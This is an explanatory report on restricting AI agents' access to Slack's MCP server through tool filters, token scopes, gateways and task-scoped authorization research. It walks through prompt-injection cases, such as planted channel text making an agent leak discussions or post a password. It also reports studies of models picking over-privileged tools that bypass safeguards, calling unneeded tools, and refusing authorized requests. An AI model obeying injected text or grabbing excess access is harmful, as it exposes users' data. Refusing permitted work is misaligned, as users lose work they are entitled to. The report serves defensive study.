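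Filters in the client are the easiest to set up. Anthropic lets developers enable or disable each tool in the request they send to Claude, and administrators of its desktop application can allow a tool, block it or make the application ask first. But an employee can connect a different client with different settings. A gateway lets a company apply one policy to all its agents. Speakeasy's gateway allows or denies each tool by team and role, while LiteLLM's grants access to the Slack server by team or by key, the credential that an agent uses to reach the gateway.

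Slack provides similar controls when its own assistant, Slackbot, is the client calling other companies' tools. On the Enterprise Grid and Enterprise+ plans, an organisation's owners and administrators can set defaults for read-only and write tools and decide who may use each tool. Slack (2026) wrote in June that Slackbot would start with read-only tools and ask for confirmation before every write. For outside agents that call Slack's tools, Slack describes approval by app and scope, not by tool.

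A list of permitted tools is safer than a list of forbidden ones, although Anthropic recommends forbidding the write tools when building a read-only assistant. Slack added five tools in May 2026, including one that creates channels, and a list that forbade every write tool in April would have missed it. LiteLLM also warns that Slack can change tool names without notice. A renamed tool could get past a list of forbidden tools, but a list of permitted tools would block it.

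Another tool may also do the same job as a hidden one. Redpanda's server can present Slack messages as database tables, which adds an `execute_query` tool. If an administrator hid `read_channel` but left the database tools on, an agent could still read any channel that the server's account can access. Redpanda advises turning off the database tools where agents should have only the ordinary Slack tools.

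### What a narrower token adds

A filter controls only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that finds the token on a developer's computer can bypass it. But if the token lacks `chat:write`, the agent still can't post, because Slack itself checks the scope.

Slack's server also appears to offer fewer tools when the token has fewer scopes. In July 2026, a user of the AI code editor Cursor reported in the forum thread *Slack MCP OAuth requests May 2026 scopes but Slack marks them unapproved* that Cursor still showed 14 Slack tools and was missing those added in May. Cursor had requested the new scopes, but Slack had not yet approved them for Cursor's app. After Slack approved them, a reply on the forum reported 19 tools.

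One participant in that discussion kept a separate local token because Slack's server had no tool for removing an emoji reaction. A filter on the MCP server would not have covered anything done with that token. Filters that block useful work may encourage more of these workarounds.

Narrowing the token can't separate permission to send messages from permission to schedule them, or confine an agent to five of a company's 400 public channels. A company that needs such restrictions must also filter the agent's calls, preferably in a gateway that holds the token so the agent never receives it.

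### A read-only agent for public channels

An agent that answers questions from public channels needs only two scopes on its user token, `search:read.public` and `channels:history`. It doesn't need `chat:write` if it answers in its own window outside Slack. In the format Anthropic uses, a developer could then permit three tools and turn off the rest:

```json
{
  "type": "mcp_toolset",
  "mcp_server_name": "slack",
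  "default_config": { "enabled": false },
  "configs": {
    "slack_search_public": { "enabled": true },
    "slack_read_channel": { "enabled": true },
    "slack_read_thread": { "enabled": true }
  }
}
```

The tool filter and the token's scopes cover different mistakes. If an injected instruction makes the model call `slack_read_channel` with a colleague's ID, the filter permits that tool and allows the call, but Slack refuses the request because the token lacks `im:history`. If someone later adds `chat:write` to the token for another feature, the filter still blocks this agent from using the posting tools.

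The agent can search every public channel. To limit it to five, the developer would have to remove the search tool and have a gateway reject any read request whose channel ID isn't on an approved list. The agent would then have to look through those channels message by message, which is slower and may miss older discussions.

Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases, and lists* explains how organisations on the Enterprise+ plan can stop AI from reading chosen channels. Slack describes the setting as covering its own search answers, canvas content and Slackbot, and doesn't mention outside agents. The setting restricts only reading, so people can still use Slackbot to post in a restricted channel.

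### Fixed app IDs and other tool servers

Every client of Slack's MCP server must use a registered Slack app with a fixed ID. Slack does not let unknown clients register themselves automatically, as some other MCP servers do. It accepts only Marketplace apps and apps that a company builds for itself. Administrators can therefore approve each client through the usual process, and Slack can log which client made each request.

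This rule can make a gateway harder to avoid. LiteLLM instructs companies to create their own Slack app and give the gateway that app's credentials. If administrators approve this app and refuse other MCP clients, employees can't skip the company's filters by connecting Cursor or Claude directly to Slack's server.

Slack lets developers reuse an existing app for MCP access. This avoids a second registration and approval, but several features then share one identity, the same problem as with Sentry and PagerDuty. Reuse would be especially unsuitable for the read-only agent if the existing app already had `chat:write` on its user tokens. Slack adds new scopes to those a user has already granted, so requesting only the agent's two scopes would not remove `chat:write`. A new app would start with a token that has no earlier scopes, and would have its own log entries.

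Slack also warns people to "think carefully" before using its server alongside others, since each may have different security. An agent can pass data between servers even if every server is secure. Suppose the read-only agent can also send email through another server. An instruction in a public Slack channel could make it email internal discussions to a stranger, even though its Slack token doesn't let it post messages.

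A company can separate the tools by running two agents with different servers, or by setting its gateway to block outgoing email in any session that has read from Slack. The second option would also prevent useful work, such as emailing a colleague a summary of a channel, unless a person could approve exceptions.

### Slack's 2025 limits on bulk reading

Before releasing these tools, Slack restricted an older way of getting data to AI systems, in which an app copies a workspace's messages to its own servers and searches them there. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) set new limits from 29 May 2025 on the two methods that read channel history and threads. Commercial apps distributed outside the Marketplace may make one request a minute, for at most 15 messages. Apps that a company builds for itself can make at least 50 requests a minute, for up to 1,000 messages each.

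At 15 messages a minute, an app can copy 21,600 messages a day. It would take more than four and a half days to read 100,000, which an internal app could read in two minutes. Slack said it wanted to stop unvetted apps from taking large amounts of data, and that bulk copies could undermine controls such as private channel membership. This reason is sound because when someone leaves a private channel, Slack stops showing it to them, but a vendor's copy may remain searchable unless the vendor updates its own permissions.

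The limits reduce how much data an app can collect but don't change what it may read. An app with `groups:history` can still read every private channel it has joined, and a single message can contain a password. The limits also don't affect a company's own agents, however broad their scopes.

Developers objected to both the purpose of the change and how Slack handled it. APIs You Won't Hate's *About Slack's new rate limits* argued that Slack seemed to be keeping its data away from language models and preventing customers from using their own messages. It also said the limits covered internal apps. Slack's *Clarifying rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* said in June 2025 that existing internal apps would keep their old limits, and Slack's current notice exempts all internal apps.

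The broader complaint seems partly justified. Slack recommended the Real-time Search API as the safer replacement, but in May 2025 only selected partners could use it, and Slack didn't release it generally until almost nine months later. Slack also forbids apps to store the results, so a vendor can't build its own index from them. Searches that match meaning as well as keywords work only if the customer's plan includes Slack's AI search. These rules reduce copies of private messages, and they also make competing products depend on Slack's search. Slack doesn't charge for a Marketplace listing, but an app has to pass Slack's review.

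Slack's changing plans were another problem. Slack had planned to apply the limits to existing installations in September 2025, moved the date to March 2026, and later exempted those installations. In *Did anything change around the Slack Integration Limits?*, a discussion among users of the work-management tool Fibery, one participant complained that Slack had changed its mind several times.

Dust, which makes AI agents for companies, stopped copying Slack data for new customers while it sought a Marketplace listing. It also split its Slack app in two, one for the bot that employees talk to and one for the data connection. Dust did this to meet Slack's new requirements, but the split could also let a customer approve the bot without approving bulk reading.

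Slack once applied the limits to internal apps by mistake. For about three hours on 26 September 2025, it rejected custom apps' requests for channel history because of a change related to AI search. Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025) attributed the error to faulty logic for telling types of app apart, and Slack reversed the change that afternoon.

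## Research on permissions that fit a single task

Suppose an employee writes a summary of an outage and tells an agent, "Post this summary in the managers' channel." The agent only needs to post that text once in that channel, but Slack's usual permission for this, `chat:write`, lets it post any text in any channel its bot belongs to. Hiding tools doesn't narrow the permission, because the agent needs the tool for sending messages. Several research groups have tried to narrow it with task-scoped authorization, which permits only the operations a task needs instead of a whole type of operation.

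### An operation and its arguments

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that an OAuth scope is the wrong kind of permission for an agent. A scope covers a type of action, such as sending a message, while a task needs that action with particular arguments, here the managers' channel and the text of the summary. If an injected instruction makes the agent change the text or send the summary to a different channel, the call still passes the scope check.

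Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes would not solve this. Each argument would multiply the number of scopes, money would have to be divided into ranges, and some values don't exist until the agent is working. For example, no scope written in advance could cover "transfer a quarter of my balance". Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets a scope include exact values, but a user would then have to approve each call.

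The argument is only partly convincing for chat apps. A channel is one item on a finite list, and Slack's withdrawn preview included the channel in the grant. An incoming webhook still limits an app to one channel. Either could keep the summary out of the guests' channel without understanding the request, but they couldn't control the text, where an attacker would put a stolen password or a link whose preview leaks data.

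### From the request to the runtime check

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues built, treats the user's request itself as the permission. Slack doesn't use it, but if Slack's tool server did, the summary would pass through these steps:

1. The employee submits the request with a digital signature, so the agent can't alter it. An intermediary program sends the signed text to every connected server, along with descriptions of all the available tools.
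2. A language model on Slack's side translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines each call Slack should expect. Here that is one call to the sending tool, with the managers' channel and the exact summary as its arguments.
4. When the agent calls the tool, Slack compares the arguments with the expected ones. If they match, it posts the message. Otherwise it asks the employee about that particular call.

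Some arguments come from another service. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Citi returns the balance, $1,200, in a signed record that also shows how Citi obtained the figure. Chase checks the signature, calculates the $300 itself and accepts a payment of that amount. If the agent tries to pay $301 or pay somebody else, Chase asks the user.

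Only the translation in step 2 uses a language model. That model doesn't read Slack messages or web pages, so an instruction planted in a channel can't reach it. But it does read tool descriptions from all the connected servers, and a hostile server might put an instruction in one. If the model can't produce a valid program after two retries, the server authorizes nothing and refers every call to the user.

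Sharma and colleagues expect translation errors to cause unnecessary questions far more often than security failures. For a wrong program to let an attack through, its arguments would have to match the attacker's by coincidence. This argument is persuasive for bank account numbers, but less so for channels with similar names. If a company has one managers' channel for staff and another that includes contractors, the agent's model and Slack's model could both choose the wrong one. The agent's call would then match Slack's program, and nobody would be asked. The paper assumes that requests are unambiguous and leaves this problem to a separate confirmation step.

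Changing the request to "Summarise the outage and post it in the managers' channel" causes more trouble, because the summary doesn't exist when the employee signs. PAuth marks anything a language model will write as unpredictable, so no text can match, and the employee has to approve the message before it goes out. The agent could instead write the summary first and put it in a revised request, but the employee would have to read and sign that too. Either way, people still have to approve messages of this kind, which is probably the most common kind a chat agent sends.

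### How PAuth performed

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in five simulated services, including 19 in Slack. They also made 634 calls that the tasks didn't require, 73 of them in Slack. These calls changed a recipient or an amount, used an unnecessary tool, or skipped a condition the user had set. They issued the calls directly instead of trying to trick a model into making them, so the results don't depend on the quality of any particular prompt injection.

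PAuth stopped all 634 calls and referred them to the user. It let 71 of the 100 tasks run without a question. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to a file or message that contained it. After the researchers rewrote those tasks, all 100 ran. One Slack task asked the agent to invite a new colleague and add her to "the necessary channels", and the details were in a message from Bob to Alice. The rewritten version gave her name and email address and listed two channels.

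In practice, the agent would do this rewriting after reading Bob's message, so an attacker who could influence that message could add a third channel. PAuth highlights the values an agent inserts, but the employee still has to notice the extra channel.

The perfect score against wrong calls is also unsurprising, because an exact comparison rejects any argument that differs from the expected one. The translation is harder, but two of the researchers inspected the results for all 100 tasks and found no errors. GPT-4.1 produced the translations, and three other models did equally well on smaller samples. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks were favourable because most were clear and self-contained.

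The check that Sharma and colleagues describe compares arguments but doesn't count calls, so it isn't clear what would stop an agent from posting the approved summary fifty times. Each connected server also receives the full text of the request. If the agent is connected to a calendar and a code-hosting service, both would get the outage summary even though neither is needed to post it.

### When there is no single smallest grant

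A less ambitious approach is to keep existing scopes and find the smallest set for each task, which assumes that a smallest set exists. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) tested this assumption on the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish.

Let M(s) be the operations that scope s allows. A grant F, which is a set of scopes, then allows

A(F) = the union of M(s) for every scope s in F.

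A grant of permissions is sufficient for a task if it allows every operation the task needs. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only some of the same operations. Two grants can both be minimal when each allows an operation the other doesn't.

Slack has a version of this problem. Suppose the managers' channel is public and the bot hasn't joined it. Besides `chat:write`, the app needs either `chat:write.public`, to post without joining, or `channels:join`, to join first. Neither scope includes the other. Here the choice depends on how the bot does the job, but Xu found that a choice can remain even when the exact operations are fixed.

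Xu's Google data covered 517 APIs with 23,852 methods. Xu generated 2,822 tasks from these, each consisting of all the methods for one type of resource, and found that 3.2% had more than one minimal grant. For Microsoft Graph, the share was between 29.8% and 33.3%, depending on the type of permission. The tasks came from the structure of the tables rather than the work of real agents, so these percentages don't measure how often an agent would have to choose between minimal grants.

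One Google task was to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Either of two scopes is minimal for it.

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

A company worried about damage would choose the read-only scope, and one worried about leaks might choose `bigquery`. Minimal grants for the same task can differ much more than this. To edit a message in a Teams channel, an app could use one that allows 6 operations or another that allows 265.

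MiniScope, which Zhu and colleagues presented in 2025, picks a set by minimising a cost. As Xu describes it, the system works out which scopes include others across ten applications, then solves an integer program, a search over yes-or-no choices, and asks the user to approve the result. A program of this kind has the general form

minimise Σ c(s)·x(s), where x(s) is 1 if the grant includes scope s and 0 if not,

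on the condition that the chosen scopes cover every operation in the task. The costs c(s) settle the BigQuery question. If they count methods, the solver picks `bigquery`. If they count methods that change something, it picks the read-only scope. Both answers are correct, but the person who set the costs has decided which risk matters, and the user who approves the result may never learn that there was an alternative.

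Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the approver, which is more honest but gives that person more to read. Platforms could avoid some of these choices by adding narrower permissions. Any two minimal grants both cover the task, so a permission for just their overlap would also cover it and be smaller than either. For the summary, Slack's incoming webhook is close to such a permission.

### Models rarely choose the least access unprompted

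Broad permissions would matter less if models reliably used the least powerful tool available. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Any of six tools can complete each task. Three are ordinary, and three have wider access or bypass a safeguard. To change an employee's manager, for example, a model can use the personnel system's standard form or write directly to its database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

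Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The small model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made over-privileged choices more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

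Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. It raised one Qwen model's refusal rate from 21.6% to 85.8% on a separate safety test, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models specifically to avoid these choices worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models in October with different prompts. In some runs, they labelled each tool with its level of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In others, they told the model to use the least privilege and to retry tools at the same level after an error. Qwen3.5-397B improved the most of the eight models.

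| What the prompt included | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Task finished with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about privilege | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the early use of powerful tools but barely changed their use overall. The model tried each ordinary tool once, then used a powerful one, although a second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked. The instruction to retry made more difference, but with both the labels and the instruction, the model still used a powerful tool in two out of five tasks.

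A model can also have a low rate because it gives up. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in only 1.5% of tasks, but it completed only 19.9% of them. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe, but an employee's message may go unsent.

Models also look up more than they were asked to. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 720 requests in eight areas, including email, banking and personnel records. A request to check a bank balance needs one tool, but a model might also fetch the transaction history. On average, each model called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as it needed. The wording of the request had the largest effect. Models called almost exactly the tools they needed when a request was precise, but 2.7 times as many as they needed when it was vague.

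The measure is strict because it counts anything beyond the literal request as excess. Human raters judged 71.2% of a sample of 340 extra calls unwanted, so some of the others were probably useful. In a chat workspace, even a helpful extra search can bring an attacker's message into the model's context.

When Zhang and colleagues put an exact list of permitted tools in the prompt, the ratio fell to 0.96 and the models still called 95% of the tools they needed. But when the list included extra tools, the models used those too, roughly in proportion to their number. A Slack grant is like the longer list because it permits more than the task needs. Writing an exact list requires knowing beforehand which tools the task needs.

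Without such a list, a model can check its own plan. Zhang and colleagues had models justify each planned call and then remove the ones they couldn't justify. On less precise requests, this reduced the ratio from 2.28 to 1.68, but the share of necessary tools called also fell, from 94% to 89%. Asking for justifications without the removal step made the results slightly worse, because the models produced justifications for keeping the calls.

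### Telling a model who may ask for what

A model might do better if it knew what the user is allowed to do and who wrote each document. In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined four agent programs, including OpenClaw, and found that none gave the model a list of the user's permissions. They then tested ten models on 135 pairs of simulated requests. The requests in each pair had the same wording, but the model should carry out one and refuse the other. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo's author is a verified employee in one version and an unverified outsider in the other.

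A model passed a pair only if it handled both versions correctly. Without information about permissions or authors, the models passed 5.8% of pairs, but this is weak evidence about their judgment because the two versions looked identical to them. It is more informative that they carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs. When the prompt stated the permissions and labelled the author of each document, the models passed 49.3% of pairs.

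The improvement came almost entirely from models refusing more unauthorized requests. The share they refused rose from 40% to 86%, while the share of authorized requests they completed stayed between 61% and 63% under every prompt. In 22% of 500 audited failures on authorized requests, the model refused because the material was sensitive, even though the user was entitled to it.

Siu and colleagues then calculated that the models would pass 62.9% of pairs if software outside the model blocked every unauthorized call. Blocking would remove the unauthorized 14% that the prompt didn't prevent, but it can't make a model do authorized work it has declined. Text in the prompt can also be forged. When the researchers put a false author label or permission inside a document, the models followed it in 25 of 300 runs.

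The memo would be difficult for PAuth too. A user who says "complete the action items in this memo" hasn't stated any of the arguments, so PAuth would prompt the user about the email regardless of whether a colleague or an outsider wrote the memo. That is safer than letting the model judge the author, but the user still has to decide.

### Choosing the tools for each task

Filtering tools separately for each task falls between a fixed tool filter and PAuth's check of every argument. Researchers have usually tested this approach on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces for prompt injection experiments. It combines 97 user tasks with attacks to make 629 test cases. The Slack part has 11 tools and pairs 21 user tasks with 5 attacks to make 105 cases. One attack tries to make the agent send a colleague a phishing link. In 2024, AgentDojo's attacks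 succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate program to detect injections reduced this to 8%.

AgentDojo's tool filter uses a language model to select only the tools that the user's request seems to need, before the agent reads any outside material. Injected text then can't make the agent call the others, as *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) explains.

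The filter still does well. In November 2026, *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reported these results for AgentDojo's defences:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Detecting injections | 7.9% | 42.1% |
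| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The detector stopped nearly as many attacks as the filter but also blocked much ordinary work. The paper's own method, which audits individual calls, reduced harmful actions to 2.0%. The researchers don't claim that this method beats the filter, because they replayed recorded runs, in which an agent can't look for a way around a block.

Agents also completed slightly more tasks under attack with the filter (56.1%) than without it (51.0%). This comparison is less reliable because, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the task needs. In one case, the injected text replaces the contents of a bill the agent is supposed to pay, so no defence could enable the agent to complete the task.

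A more basic limit is that the filter can rule out an attack only if the attack needs a tool the filter has removed. If the user asks only for a summary of the incident channel, the filter can remove the sending tool, and an instruction hidden in the channel can't make the agent post anything. If the user also wants the summary posted to the managers, the sending tool has to stay, and the hidden instruction can make the agent use it to post a password in the guests' channel.

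AgentDojo's low attack rate therefore depends partly on how often its user tasks and attacks need different tools. An agent that posts messages all day would probably get less protection. A channel allowlist would stop the message to the guests, but keeping a secret out of the managers' channel also requires checking the text.

The filter also has to select tools before the agent has read the messages that determine which ones it needs. If a message from Bob lists the channels a new colleague should join, the filter must either keep the tool for adding people before the need for it is known, or remove it and cause the task to fail.

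### Permissions that expand and contract

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a system for tasks whose access needs change along the way. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more within limits set by its owner. Extra access expires after a fixed time, and until then it uses up a budget that refills gradually. Some combinations of access are forbidden however much budget remains. The main one combines untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something, which resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft.

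The cost per minute of the extra access is

s × Σ h·w.

Here w is the power of each permission. The researchers suggest values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when an agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. When the session has one of the combination's three elements, s is 1.5. When it has two, s is 3, and the system refuses the third.

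Suppose the agent has to read the incident channel, write a summary and post it, and only staff can write in that channel. If h stays at 1, reading sensitive messages uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to post adds a second element and raises the rate to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12. An agent that reads for ten minutes and then holds both permissions for one minute uses 27 units. Holding both for all eleven minutes would use 132. This gives the agent a reason to request posting access late and give it up early, which leaves less time for an injected instruction to exploit it.

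The rule against the forbidden combination could block even a routine summary. If an alert in the incident channel quotes text that a website visitor typed, the session also contains untrusted input, and the system would block the agent from posting for the rest of the session. The block would remain even if the agent gave up its reading access, because the messages are already in the model's context. This is sound security, but the owner would have to approve an exception for the agent to post the summary.

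Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with a simulated attack on a programming agent. An injected instruction makes the agent collect private code and try to publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, but the system blocks both attempts to publish. The researchers chose the numbers to make the behaviour visible, so the example doesn't show that the design works in practice. They also acknowledge that a leak can take only seconds. The budget would be little use against an attacker who needed to read only one message and already had a way to send it out.

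It is also uncertain whether models would try to save their budget. The October test with ToolPrivBench, which the same three researchers ran with Vallati, suggests that showing a model the cost of its tools mainly delays its use of powerful ones. That test had no budget that could run out, so a real limit might have more effect.

### Approvals and enforcement

All of these systems sometimes have to ask a person. If an employee gave an agent 20 requests a day as loosely worded as the original tasks in PAuth's test, about six would lead to a question, and more if the agent often had to write its own messages. PAuth's questions are specific, so an employee can answer "Post this text in the guests' channel?" more easily than a request for `chat:write`. But specific questions also become routine. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its programming agent approved 93%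 of permission prompts, although most of those requests may have been legitimate.

The elastic design combines requests that arrive close together. In the simulated attack, the owner received one question about 22 private repositories during a task meant only to summarise reported problems. That request is easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts. Parkinson and colleagues want the system to write the explanation from its own records, since an injected instruction could control the agent's account of why it needs access. They haven't yet tested whether owners would make better decisions.

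The permission must also be enforced when the model doesn't follow it. PAuth is strongest if Slack performs the check itself, because then even an agent that has the token can't send a different message. Slack would have to run a language model to translate every request into rules, store those rules and manage the signatures. The translation costs only 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task on average, but each connected service would have to pay for its own.

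Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies could begin with a trusted intermediary that performs PAuth's check and then makes an ordinary OAuth request. A company could build this into a gateway that already filters its agents' tools. Slack would still receive a token with `chat:write`, so the limit on channel and text would cover only calls that pass through the gateway, as with any tool filter. The elastic design has the same weakness because it can limit only access that its own software has issued.
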